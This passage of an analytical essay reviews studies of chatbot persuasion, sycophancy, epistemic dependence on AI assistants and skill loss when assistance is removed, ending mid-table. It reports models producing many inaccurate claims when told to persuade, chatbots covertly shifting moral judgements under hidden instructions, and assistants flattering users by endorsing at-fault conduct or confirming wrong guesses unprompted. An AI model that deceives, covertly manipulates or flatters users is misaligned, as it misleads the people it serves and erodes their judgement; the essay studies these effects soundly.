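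The most persuasive models and instructions produced many checkable claims. Across instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Telling the model to use moral reframing (putting a case in terms of the listener's own values) or deep canvassing (a long, sympathetic exchange of experiences), two techniques that human campaigners use, worked less well than telling it to be as persuasive as it could. That fits Akbulut and colleagues' finding that manipulative cues such as guilt and fear gave a model no significant advantage on public policy.

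Whether changing people's minds with facts counts as rational persuasion depends partly on whether those facts are accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the models' claims, using a model with web search whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT‑4o was told to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, but only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive settings would shift opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

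The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims. Telling one large model to make information up did not make it significantly more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the conditions, inaccurate claims did not increase persuasiveness once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

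Rational persuasion, however, means giving reasons that a person can assess. Twenty-five claims in nine minutes leaves about 20 seconds for each, including the time to read the rest of the reply and type an answer. Nobody can check facts at that rate, so the user is responding to what looks like a great deal of evidence and has to take most of it on trust. Whether that counts as manipulation depends on which account of manipulation one prefers, but it falls short of the ideal of being convinced by reasons.

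People's patience may limit how far chatbots change their opinions in everyday life. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to sit through long, dense political arguments with a chatbot. Their participants stayed for seven turns on average when they could have left after two without losing their basic fee, but these were survey-takers recruited to discuss politics.

### Pushing moral judgements

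Political opinions on unfamiliar policies may be fairly easy to change. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested moral judgments, which ought to be more stable. Fifty-three people recruited through the University of Hong Kong rated the immorality of various acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. They then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to change their rating. For four others, a different chatbot kept to non-moral conversation.

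If someone's rating was above five, the chatbot argued for leniency, and if it was below five, it argued for strictness. Among people it pushed towards leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the conversation and was 6.81 two weeks later. Only 26 people had scenarios where it pushed them towards strictness, and their average rose from 3.19 to 4.44, then to 4.67. Ratings in the control condition did not change significantly.

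Teng and colleagues write that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but the later ratings did not differ statistically significantly from the immediate ones in either direction, so it is safer to say that the effect lasted. A bigger concern is that the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale. People who give an extreme rating tend to give a less extreme one when asked again, even if nobody has talked to them, and the control ratings started near the middle, where there is less room for this. The researchers report further analyses that exclude this explanation, but the study would have been more convincing if the chatbot had pushed some people away from the middle.

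Because participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, the paper also concludes that they were unaware of the influence. That doesn't follow, since a person can notice that a chatbot is arguing for something and still like it. "Moral values" is also a broad term for ratings of a few short scenarios, especially as the effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoers was inconsistent.

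### Assistants that agree

A sycophantic assistant, unlike the models in these experiments, has no position of its own to promote.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 widely used models endorse what their users have done. They selected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a conflict, all by posters the community had judged to be at fault. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. No one had instructed the models to flatter, so this is evidence about ordinary assistants.

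The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a model over eight rounds. One version of the model endorsed what the person had done about as often as commercial models do, and the other disapproved. Afterwards, people who had talked to the endorsing version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. Two experiments with imaginary conflicts found larger effects. In one of these, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Participants trusted the reply less when told it came from an AI, but its agreement affected their judgement just as much. Similarly, warning people about autocomplete did not reduce its influence.

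These experiments compared agreement with disapproval. The groups may have differed because agreement made people surer of themselves, because disapproval made them less sure, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that participants often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included a neutral assistant that offered several perspectives without taking sides. In the longest of their five studies, 1,364 people either had no AI or discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant every other day for three weeks. Those with the sycophantic assistant felt more certain of their views than those with the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than those with the neutral one. In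 a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or take that person's perspective less, than a neutral conversation did.

However, users of the sycophantic assistant felt better understood, expressed a stronger intention to follow its advice, and became nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group). An assistant's agreement may therefore do more to bring the manager in case 4 back than to make her more certain of her view, at least when the question is whether a friend was rude.

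A question with a right answer may be another matter. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that agreement can mislead even a perfectly logical user. Suppose that someone is trying to discover a rule h. After seeing some initial data d₀, they hold each possible rule with probability p(h | d₀). They tell the assistant their current guess, h\*, receive a new example d₁, and update their beliefs in the standard way:

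p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

If the assistant draws its examples from reality, repeating this process leads the user towards the truth. If it instead draws them from p(d | h\*), the examples fit whatever the user has just guessed. The updated probability of each rule, averaged over all the guesses users might make and all the examples they might then see, is then exactly p(h | d₀), the same as before the examples, so users as a group learn nothing. But each user keeps seeing examples that fit their own guess and grows more confident in it.

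Suppose users are choosing between two rules for a number sequence, "even numbers rising by two" and "any even numbers", and think them equally likely. The sequence 8‑10‑12 has a 1 in 10 chance of appearing under the first rule and a 1 in 1,000 chance under the second. If a user guesses "rising by two", the assistant shows her 8‑10‑12, and her confidence rises from 50% to 99%. If a user guesses "any even numbers", the assistant shows her a sequence such as 4‑18‑6, which rules out the other rule, and she becomes certain. All the users are now more confident, but they are still evenly split. Their only mistake was to assume that the assistant had chosen its examples without regard to their guesses.

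Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to find the rule behind the sequence 2‑4‑6, which was that all three numbers are even. Over three rounds, participants stated a guess and their confidence in it, and GPT‑5.1 gave them another sequence. When the sequences were random sets of even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule. When the model was instructed to confirm their guesses, 8.4% did. When it had no instructions about which sequences to choose, 5.9% did, and participants' confidence rose about as much as when the model was instructed to confirm their guesses.

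This is some of the most direct evidence that an assistant can mislead people without being told to. But it comes from a number game, and the model may have picked confirming examples as a natural way to run the game rather than to please anyone. The evidence on political and personal topics conflicts. Batista and Griffiths report that Rathje and colleagues (2025) found that brief conversations with sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and raised their opinion of their own intelligence. But in the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who used sycophantic AI did not rate themselves significantly more favourably against the average person than people who used neutral AI did.

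### People who barely move

Some experiments have found hardly any persuasion. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues assigned each of 266 people one of 50 controversial topics. Some debated it for at least ten minutes with a chatbot that initially took the opposite side, while a control group read an opposing statement and could search the web. The participants' opinions barely shifted, while the chatbot's position moved considerably more, towards the participant's.

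Perhaps a model that tends to agree with its user is less persuasive because it gives ground whenever the user pushes back, whereas the models in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues were explicitly instructed to persuade people. But a study of 266 people divided among three groups could also easily have missed a modest shift in opinion.

In a larger and longer study, *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) had 770 Italians talk to one of four models once a week for four weeks. Each person discussed a single topic throughout, either climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. Participants' convictions stayed largely stable. People reported more change if they trusted AI more, or were more agreeable, more extraverted or fonder of effortful thinking.

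The "only" in that title is too strong. In the first three rounds of each conversation, the website offered participants ready-made challenges to send, such as "Are you sure about what you wrote?", which would put most people on their guard. Of the 2,545 people invited, 814 finished all four weeks, and they may not be typical. Most importantly, the study measured influence by asking people how strong their initial arguments were and how much the conversation had changed their views. Such answers can be unreliable, since most users of the slanted autocomplete would have wrongly told a researcher that it hadn't influenced them.

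### Ordinary discussion and the deliberative poll

A change of opinion may also be an improvement. Someone who changes their mind about a carbon tax after learning what it costs has no obvious cause for complaint. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) found that conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search. Chatbot users could still end up with a one-sided selection of facts, which a test of knowledge might not detect.

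Judging whether a shift in opinion is an improvement requires a standard, and people who disagree about politics will disagree about which way opinions should move. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) try to avoid this problem by basing their standard on a process, the deliberative poll developed by the political scientist James Fishkin. Organisers gather a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss policy proposals in small groups and let them question experts with competing views. Surveys before and after show how opinions changed. Hewitt and colleagues argue that if talking to an assistant moves people in the same direction as this process does, that is some reason to think the influence is acceptable, whichever party it favours.

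The researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. The proposals covered taxes and benefits, climate and energy, voting reform and how chatbots should behave. Then 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six models: GPT‑5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters discussed a set of the proposals, and the rest, the control group, talked about travel. The researchers gave the models only light instructions to act as a discussion partner and didn't tell them to persuade. This makes the study one of the closest approximations to ordinary use, although they chose the topics and supplied an opening message.

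About 44% of the people who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. The shifts were small compared with those produced by models instructed to persuade. Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after conversations with the models. This association was statistically significant for both the general political questions (p = 0.02) and the questions about chatbots (p = 0.01). The control group showed no such pattern, so merely using a chatbot or answering the same questions twice cannot explain it.

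Conversations with the models left the average gap between Democrats and Republicans essentially unchanged (+0.03 points on a scale from 0 to 10), whereas the gap had shrunk by 0.31 points in the original polls. Opinions as a whole became slightly more spread out, though not significantly more than in the control group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be the reason, because an assistant may tell people what they want to hear more often than a fellow citizen from the other party would, but they did not test this. The unchanged gap would fit the idea that agreement leaves a population as divided as before, but it could also have a simpler explanation, that nobody in a private chat has to face a person who disagrees.

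The benchmark has other limits, most of which the researchers point out. Someone has to select the briefing materials for a deliberative poll, and no selection is entirely neutral. The ideal of deliberation comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the data are American. Polls go out of date, which is why the researchers left out immigration. An assistant that gave people a good reason to move in the opposite direction from the poll would score badly, even though it had done something useful. An assistant could also use clever flattery to produce the same shifts as a well-run citizens' assembly, which is one reason the researchers advise developers not to train models to match the polls.

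The researchers found no significant overall difference in how the six models changed people's views, although participants found some models much more accurate, compelling and enjoyable than others. DeepSeek V3.1 was near the top on most of these measures and GPT‑5 near the bottom. A user who distrusts one assistant's influence and switches to another may therefore notice a change in the conversation without much change in its effect on their views.

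## When a habit of using an assistant becomes harmful dependence

A user who learns that different assistants shift opinions by similar amounts may decide to rely on none of them and think for herself. That could be wise for a single question, but as a general policy it would leave her badly informed, because people learn most of what they know from others.

### Why relying on others is often rational

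Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, begins with things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. He could check any one of them, but he doesn't have time to check them all. Similarly, a patient who believes her doctor's diagnosis hasn't done the research behind it, probably couldn't, and might not understand the doctor's reasons if she heard them. But she can have good reasons to think that the doctor has good reasons, and for Hardwig that is enough to make her belief rational. Otherwise people would become less rational as their society learned more, since each person could check a smaller share of what was known.

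It follows that rational people sometimes refuse to think for themselves. A patient who reads a little about her symptoms and then overrules her doctor has replaced a better judgement with a worse one. She can ask other doctors whether hers is any good, but then she is relying on them. Experts depend on each other too. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. Preparing the equipment took about 50 person-years and collecting the data took perhaps another 50, and many of the authors wouldn't know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number. Hardwig concludes that either people can know things without having the evidence themselves, or only the group knows them.

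Hardwig also gives reasons not to defer. An expert may have a stake in the answer, lie, or cover for colleagues. Sometimes a layperson can't find out who the experts are, or the best ones disagree. A chain of people trusting each other also has to end with someone who has the evidence. When an assistant repeats an established finding about smoking, the chain runs back through its training text to the researchers who did the work. A finding the assistant makes up has no such researchers behind it, but can look the same to the user.

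### When a tool becomes part of thinking

People also hand mental work to objects such as calculators, satellite navigation and the internet, which is called cognitive offloading (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026). In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers go further and argue that some tools are part of their user's mind. A Tetris player can rotate a falling shape with a button in about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, or imagine the rotation in about 1,000. Players often press the button just to see whether the shape will fit. Everyone would call this process thinking if it happened inside the head, so Clark and Chalmers also call it thinking when it happens on the screen.

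Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address, just as someone else would search her memory. They say that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook. They point out that he rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, can get at the information easily, accepts it automatically, and wrote it there because he had consciously accepted it earlier.

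An assistant could have the first three features for a heavy user. *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) describes building such "hybrid thinking systems" as part of human nature. But assistants usually lack the fourth feature, though Clark and Chalmers are not sure it is necessary. Otto's notebook contains his own past judgements, whereas an assistant often gives its user an answer she has never considered. The extended-mind view is therefore a better defence of using an assistant to search one's own notes than of accepting its opinion on a contract. The view can also count against the developer, because Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. If so, secretly slanting an assistant could resemble tampering with its users' memories.

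Automatic acceptance also makes errors hard to catch. New Scientist reports a 2019 University of Waterloo study in which volunteers typed out a list of words to help them remember it. When an extra word appeared in the list, they were highly confident that it had been there all along. In *What 'Extended Me' Knows*, Clark says that the more a tool looks like part of the mind, the less it looks like something its user could skilfully check. His solution is that the brain does some of the checking unconsciously. That might work for an entry that looks odd, but an assistant's errors are often as fluent as its correct answers.

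The philosophers Adam Carter and Jesper Kallestrup would add a further condition for counting a tool as part of someone's mind, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Extended Epistemology*. The person must first have endorsed the tool's reliability in a way that is itself reliable and not circular. Their chapter, *Extended circularity*, argues that attempts to meet this condition seem to end up circular anyway. A user who asks an assistant whether its last answer was right faces a simple version of this problem. She can avoid that circularity by checking the answer against a source that is unlikely to share the assistant's errors.

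### Why an assistant is not just another expert

Schneider (2024), in *Chatbot Epistemology*, doubts that people can rely on chatbots as they rely on experts. Schneider argues that chatbots fail by both of the main philosophical standards for telling knowledge from a lucky guess. The first standard requires a belief to come from a process that usually gets things right, as eyesight does, even if the person can't explain how it works. Schneider argues that chatbots fail this standard because they make things up, reproduce biases and flatter their users. The second requires the person to have access to what justifies the belief. Chatbots fail this one, on Schneider's account, because ordinary users can't tell how a chatbot produced an answer, what data lie behind it, whether anyone has tampered with it, or how to trace a mistake.

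The complaint about reliability concerns the models of August 2024, and Schneider accepts that each system must be judged separately. The complaint is weaker for better models. The demand for access to how an assistant reaches its answers seems too strict, since nobody can trace how a doctor's brain arrives at a diagnosis. Patients rely on the doctor's training and record, and users could rely on an assistant's record in much the same way.

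But another of Schneider's arguments, the "challenge of diachronic justification", applies to good models too. Evidence that a system is reliable concerns the version that somebody tested. When the developer changes the model's parameters, that evidence no longer automatically applies, and users may not know about the change. One could reply that developers test new versions and that most are improvements, so the old version's record is still some evidence about the new one. Doctors change too, but usually gradually, and one doctor's decline doesn't affect every patient in the country, whereas OpenAI's update that made GPT‑4o more flattering reached ChatGPT's users in about two days.

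An assistant's record of accuracy can also mislead users, because a sycophantic model may be less accurate when the user has already stated a wrong answer. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) surveys how people decide whether to believe more familiar sources and concludes that chatbots present a new problem.

In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) raises a concern that becomes more serious as assistants improve. Hila reserves the word "knowledge" for true beliefs whose grounds a person understands. On this account, a language model reliably passes on information whose grounds other people established, but it does not have those grounds itself. If its answers are nearly always right, users have little reason to work out why, and a society of such users would gradually produce less of this reflective knowledge.

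Hardwig's physicists are a problem for this definition because none of them fully understands the grounds for their own result. Hila does leave room for trust. People who lack the grounds for a claim should keep assessing how reliable its source is, and Hila's requirements apply within people's own areas of competence. A tourist need not understand how a museum sets its opening hours, but a lawyer who asks about a contract should understand the answer. A textbook doesn't understand its contents either, and people learn from textbooks because the reader can come to understand them. An assistant can also explain its answers, so Hila's argument depends on whether people will bother to follow the explanations, which experiments would need to test.

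### Belief offloading and the teacher

Looking up a phone number is different from letting an assistant decide what one thinks of one's partner. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, call the latter belief offloading, which they define as using an outside source to form, maintain or revise a belief. They give three conditions:

1. The person adopts the belief at least partly because of how the system presented, combined or recommended it.
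2. The person then reasons from the belief or acts on it.
3. The belief persists, and continues to guide what the person thinks and does in other situations.

In one of their examples, a user asks for help wording a complaint to a romantic partner, which is ordinary cognitive offloading. But the assistant also suggests that the partner was inconsiderate. The user starts an argument because of this, and from then on makes decisions about the relationship believing that the partner doesn't respect them. This may lead to other beliefs about the partner.

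In another example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks where to buy groceries, and the assistant suggests Waitrose, a relatively expensive store. The newcomer keeps shopping there and comes to identify with a "posh" crowd. If the newcomer had asked for good prices and quality, and the assistant had compared Waitrose with the cheaper ALDI, Guingrich and colleagues would call it only cognitive offloading. Unlike the bare suggestion, the comparison gives the newcomer a basis for choosing. But a friend who said "try Waitrose" could have started the same habit, and few people would worry about that.

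The conditions also fit learning from a teacher. A pupil comes to believe that the heart pumps blood around the body because a teacher says so, uses the idea in an exam, and still believes it at forty. All three conditions hold, and the lesson would have failed without the third. Guingrich and colleagues try to distinguish belief offloading from ordinary testimony by saying that the system generates or frames the belief in a way the person would not have come up with alone. Teachers do that too, since most pupils would never have worked out the circulation of the blood themselves.

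The three conditions are better read as a test for deep influence, which may or may not be bad. Guingrich and colleagues come closer to identifying the harm when they distinguish offloading from delegation. Someone who delegates asks an assistant to collect the arguments and then makes up her own mind. Someone who offloads endorses a claim mainly because the assistant did, or believes it only while the assistant keeps affirming it. Hardwig would say that endorsing a claim because a good source does is often rational. Needing continual reassurance is more worrying. AIhub's *It's tempting to offload your thinking to AI* (2026) contrasts offloading with scaffolding, in which outside help builds up the learner's own thinking. A good teacher comments on a student's essay without writing it, and the student needs less help over time.

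### Six criteria

So much reliance is harmless that a useful test has to let most of it through. Six criteria seem to capture what people worry about:

1. The user's trust tracks reliability, so she relies on the assistant more where it does well and less where it does badly.
2. She can notice errors, or at least the serious ones.
3. Any skill she loses is not one she needs to judge the assistant.
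4. She can stop using it.
5. She still has alternatives, such as colleagues, books or her own judgement.
6. She would accept the arrangement if she were fully informed about it.

Calculator use shows why the third criterion is about particular skills. Someone who forgets how to do long division loses little, but if she also loses any sense of how big the answer should be, she can no longer tell that she has typed an extra zero.

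However, none of the criteria is strictly necessary. Most patients can't notice a doctor's errors, but they can get a second opinion, and other doctors may notice them. Otto can't stop using his notebook, but relying on it does him no harm. Someone who reads horoscopes for fun has no reason to care how reliable they are.

Meeting the criteria on trust, errors, skills and alternatives helps protect people from being wrong without finding out, and one of these protections can make up for the lack of another. Being able to stop and being willing to accept the arrangement concern whether the user is in charge of it. Dependence seems harmful if the user has no working protection against errors that matter to her, or if she wants to stop using the assistant and can't.

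Two of the criteria, whether users can notice errors and whether they accept the assistant's influence, are hard to apply. People may overestimate their ability to notice errors. PsyPost's *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?* describes laboratory puzzles in which participants often submitted a chatbot's wrong answers, and many kept doing so when correct answers earned them a bonus. Acceptance is hard to assess because a source can shape the standards by which its user judges it. A guru's follower, for example, may sincerely approve of the guru's influence. It helps somewhat to ask whether the follower would approve if fully informed, for instance about how often the guru has been wrong, but philosophers disagree about what makes such approval a person's own.

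### What everyday results hide

Suppose two people put the same 100 questions to an assistant, which gets 90 of them right. User A corrects half of its errors and never changes a right answer. User B accepts every answer. A gets 95 right and B gets 90. Then an update cuts the assistant's score to 60. A, still correcting half of the errors, now gets 80 right, and B gets 60.

If the assistant gets a share r of its answers right and the user catches a share c of its errors, checking adds c × (1 − r) to the user's score. When r is high, this gain is small even for someone who checks well, so everyday results show little of the difference between A and B. The table adds two variations on A.

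| User | Right answers when the assistant gets 90 | Right answers when the assistant gets 60 |
|---|---|---|
| A, who catches half the errors | 95 | 80 |
| A after losing practice, catching one error in ten | 91 | 64 |
| A if she also overrules one right answer in ten | 86 | 74 |
| B, who always defers | 90 | 60 |

If A loses most of her ability to catch errors, her everyday score falls by only four points, which she might put down to chance. After the update, the same loss lowers her score by 16 points.

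A can also judge how well the assistant is doing from the errors she catches. The number rises from 5 to 20 per hundred after the update, so she has a good chance of noticing the change. B catches no errors before or after the update, so he will find out only if a wrong answer causes visible trouble. But he could protect himself without A's expertise. If he compared ten randomly chosen answers with an independent source, he would find on average one error before the update and four after it.

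The assumption that A never overrules a right answer is generous. If she overrules one right answer in ten, she scores four points lower than B when the assistant is working well, like Hardwig's patient who overrules her doctor, and 14 points higher when it isn't. Her checking leaves her better off than B overall only if the assistant is in its worse state more than about 22% of the time (4 ÷ 18), assuming that all errors are equally serious. So someone who is bad at judging the answers can reasonably defer to the assistant and occasionally compare its answers with other sources.

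### Prose suggestions

Writing has no answer key, so it is harder to say what counts as an error. Writers disagree about whether to accept an assistant's prose suggestions. Some refuse all of them when working out ideas, though they may still use an assistant as a thesaurus or ask it for feedback on a draft. They argue that people find out what they think by struggling to put it into words, so a borrowed sentence changes the idea as well as the wording. They also say that recognising a good sentence is a different skill from producing one, just as many children of immigrants understand their parents' language but can't speak it. A writer can remove only the AI habits she can detect. If she can no longer detect them because she has stopped composing her own sentences, she fails the third criterion.

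The obvious reply is that by this reasoning nobody could learn from an editor. Suppose a pupil insists that she can't shorten her summary any further. Her teacher crosses out the superfluous words in two sentences without explanation, and the pupil sees how to do the rest. A writer stuck on a clumsy sentence may learn from an assistant's version in the same way, when she might otherwise have left the sentence as it was. Even bad suggestions can help. If every version misses the point, the writer may realise that she had no clear point and delete the sentence.

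Writers who accept an assistant's suggestions and writers who refuse them agree on a good deal. Those who accept them admit that pasting them in without thinking teaches very little, and that seeing an expert rewrite a whole paragraph doesn't enable anyone to write like the expert. Those who refuse them admit that examples help beginners and can teach narrow skills, such as cutting unnecessary words. They disagree mostly about self-control. A strict rule against accepting suggestions protects writers who believe they are using them thoughtfully but have stopped making the effort.

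Suggestions can affect a writer's opinions as well as her skill. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) coin the word "midtended" for work that lies between what a person intends and what a tool contributes. An accepted suggestion fits that description because the writer chose the sentence but didn't set out to write it. That may help explain why slanted autocomplete changed people's opinions.

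The criteria don't support a total ban. Someone who drafts business emails in her third language may not mind never becoming a stylist, as long as she can tell whether the text expresses what she means. A novelist or a student has more to lose, because composing is the skill they want. Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025) approach learning from the extended-mind view, but they still warn in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts* that generative AI may reduce students' mental activity. A student could try each sentence before asking for help, and then see whether she asks less often over the months, as one would expect if she were working with a good editor.

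### The scripted messages and the constant check

In case 3, users ask an assistant exactly how to word their romantic messages and when to send them. They have little chance of finding out how reliable the advice is, because they never learn how the other person would have answered a message they wrote themselves. Even a warm reply might be a response to the assistant's wording rather than to the sender. To judge a draft, users need to know what they feel and how the other person will take it, which people normally learn by writing their own messages and sometimes getting them wrong. If users stop doing that, they lose the skill they need to judge the assistant's drafts.

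The clearest sign of harm is that some users regretted a message as soon as they had sent it. They noticed the error too late, and on reflection they apparently wouldn't accept relying on the assistant in this way. But a shy user who asks for help with a first message, finds that it sounds like him and writes the next one alone passes most of the tests. Long exchanges don't prove that a user is unable to stop, though someone who has stopped asking friends for advice has fewer alternatives to the assistant. None of the tests covers the recipient, who may have a complaint even if the sender is content.

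In case 4, the manager forms her own view of a contract and then waits for the assistant to confirm it. Her behavior does not fit the first condition for belief offloading well, because the view was already hers. It does fit the broader definition, which includes using an outside source to maintain a belief.

The value of the confirmation depends on how she asks. Suppose she is right about 70% of yes-or-no questions about her contracts, and the assistant is right about 90% of them when it doesn't know her view. If she asks without revealing her view and the assistant agrees with her, the chance that she is right rises from 70% to about 95%. Now suppose she gives her view first, and the assistant agrees with her 90% of the time when she is right and 80% of the time when she is wrong. Its agreement then raises the chance only to about 72%. If she feels equally reassured in both cases, her trust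 doesn't depend on how reliable the agreement is. She could fix much of this by asking before she gives her view and by occasionally showing a contract to a lawyer.

It is harder to judge whether a friend's remark was rude. The assistant didn't hear the tone of voice, and a lawyer can't settle the question later. The manager could ask the friend or someone else who was there, but she is less likely to if the assistant has already agreed with her. If she also can't trust her own impression until she has checked it with the assistant, she is losing the judgement she needs to notice when the assistant is wrong.

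Either answer would do for the users who asked whether to shower or eat first, so they may never receive a harmful one. But a person who worries about reaching a message limit because she can't decide such things without an assistant is not free to stop using it. She probably would not have agreed at the start to depend on it this way.

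## What happens to skill and judgement when the assistant is taken away

In the arithmetic about users A and B, A lost practice and then caught fewer of the assistant's errors. Researchers can test whether this happens to real users by giving some people an assistant for a while, taking it away, and comparing them with people who never had it.

The results are easy to misread because they can reflect three different problems. People may have less skill than they would have had without the assistant. They may have the skill but make less effort. Or they may do well on their own but fail to catch the assistant's errors. These problems need different remedies, such as teaching for a pupil who never learned fractions and motivation for one who has stopped trying.

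### Less learned from practice

The best-known experiment, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), took place in a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classrooms spent four 90-minute sessions on maths, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some classes practised with a GPT‑4 chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, others used a version that gave hints designed by teachers instead of answers, and the rest had no AI. In each session, everyone then took a test without help.

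The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* found that pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI but scored 17% lower on the test. The version that gave hints raised practice results by 127%, yet its users only matched the pupils without AI on the test, according to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*. The hints seem to have prevented most of the harm without adding measurable learning. A teacher who judged progress by the practice problems would have ranked the three groups wrongly. In a more recent experiment with logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people also did systematically worse alone than their earlier performance with AI suggested.

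Working adults can have the same trouble. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library (ready-made code) for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half of them had an assistant based on GPT‑4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant averaged about 50% and the other group about two-thirds, a large gap (0.74 standard deviations). The assistant didn't save significant time, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

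The study was a single session with one library, and the quiz came straight afterwards, so the programmers who learned less might have caught up within a week of real work. But the researchers did make sure the control group worked without AI. In an early pilot on a different recruitment platform, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

People may also remember less of what they produce with an assistant. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports an experiment with 55 students. Immediately after the work, 85% of those who had worked alone could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 48% of those who had used ChatGPT. Two days later, 4% of the first group and 41% of the second couldn't recall any line. But the students without AI had spent nearly twice as long on one task (11.4 minutes compared with 5.9), which may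 be why they remembered more.

### When people learn more

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave everyone the same amount of time, and their results point the other way. In supervised computer rooms, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. Students in half of the rooms were allowed to use generative AI and given a ChatGPT account, while those in the other rooms were forbidden to use it. All students then took a short test, and about a week later they took another test and wrote another essay, all without help.

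Students without AI access got 56.3% of the first test right, and those with access scored 7.2 percentage points higher, a gain of 0.28 standard deviations. A week later the gain was 3.9 points, or 0.21 standard deviations. Graders also rated unaided essays 0.24 standard deviations higher when the students had previously had access.

The real gain may be smaller. The two results from the later session narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068 and p = 0.083). Students with AI access also broke the rules of the first test more often, and excluding those who admitted to it reduces the immediate gain to 0.15 standard deviations. However, nobody broke the rules in the later session, and the results show no sign of the harm that Bastani and colleagues found.

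Other experiments have found gains. Contractor and Reyes averaged 14 other studies and got 0.19 standard deviations in favour of AI (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). Many of those studies used specially designed tutors, so the average is weak evidence about ordinary chatbots. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an experiment with 274 people, those who received maths help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those without help. *AI Cosmos* (2026) compared a purpose-built environment for learning programming against an AI model acting as a teacher and an ordinary chatbot. Students in the purpose-built environment improved most on problems they solved alone, but each group had fewer than 20 people.

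The largest gain came from an experiment in which the AI did none of the task. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a trial by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated their attempts and coached them. The participants improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most of the aspects measured.

### Giving up sooner

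A low score after the assistant is removed can reflect low effort as well as low skill. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tried to measure effort separately by giving people a button to skip a problem. In three experiments, they recruited American adults online and gave some of them GPT‑5 in a sidebar, preloaded with the answers. After 11 or 12 fraction problems, or five reading questions, they removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone. The table compares the two groups on those three problems.

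| Experiment | People analysed | Solved (had AI / never had AI) | Skipped (had AI / never had AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% (not significant) |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

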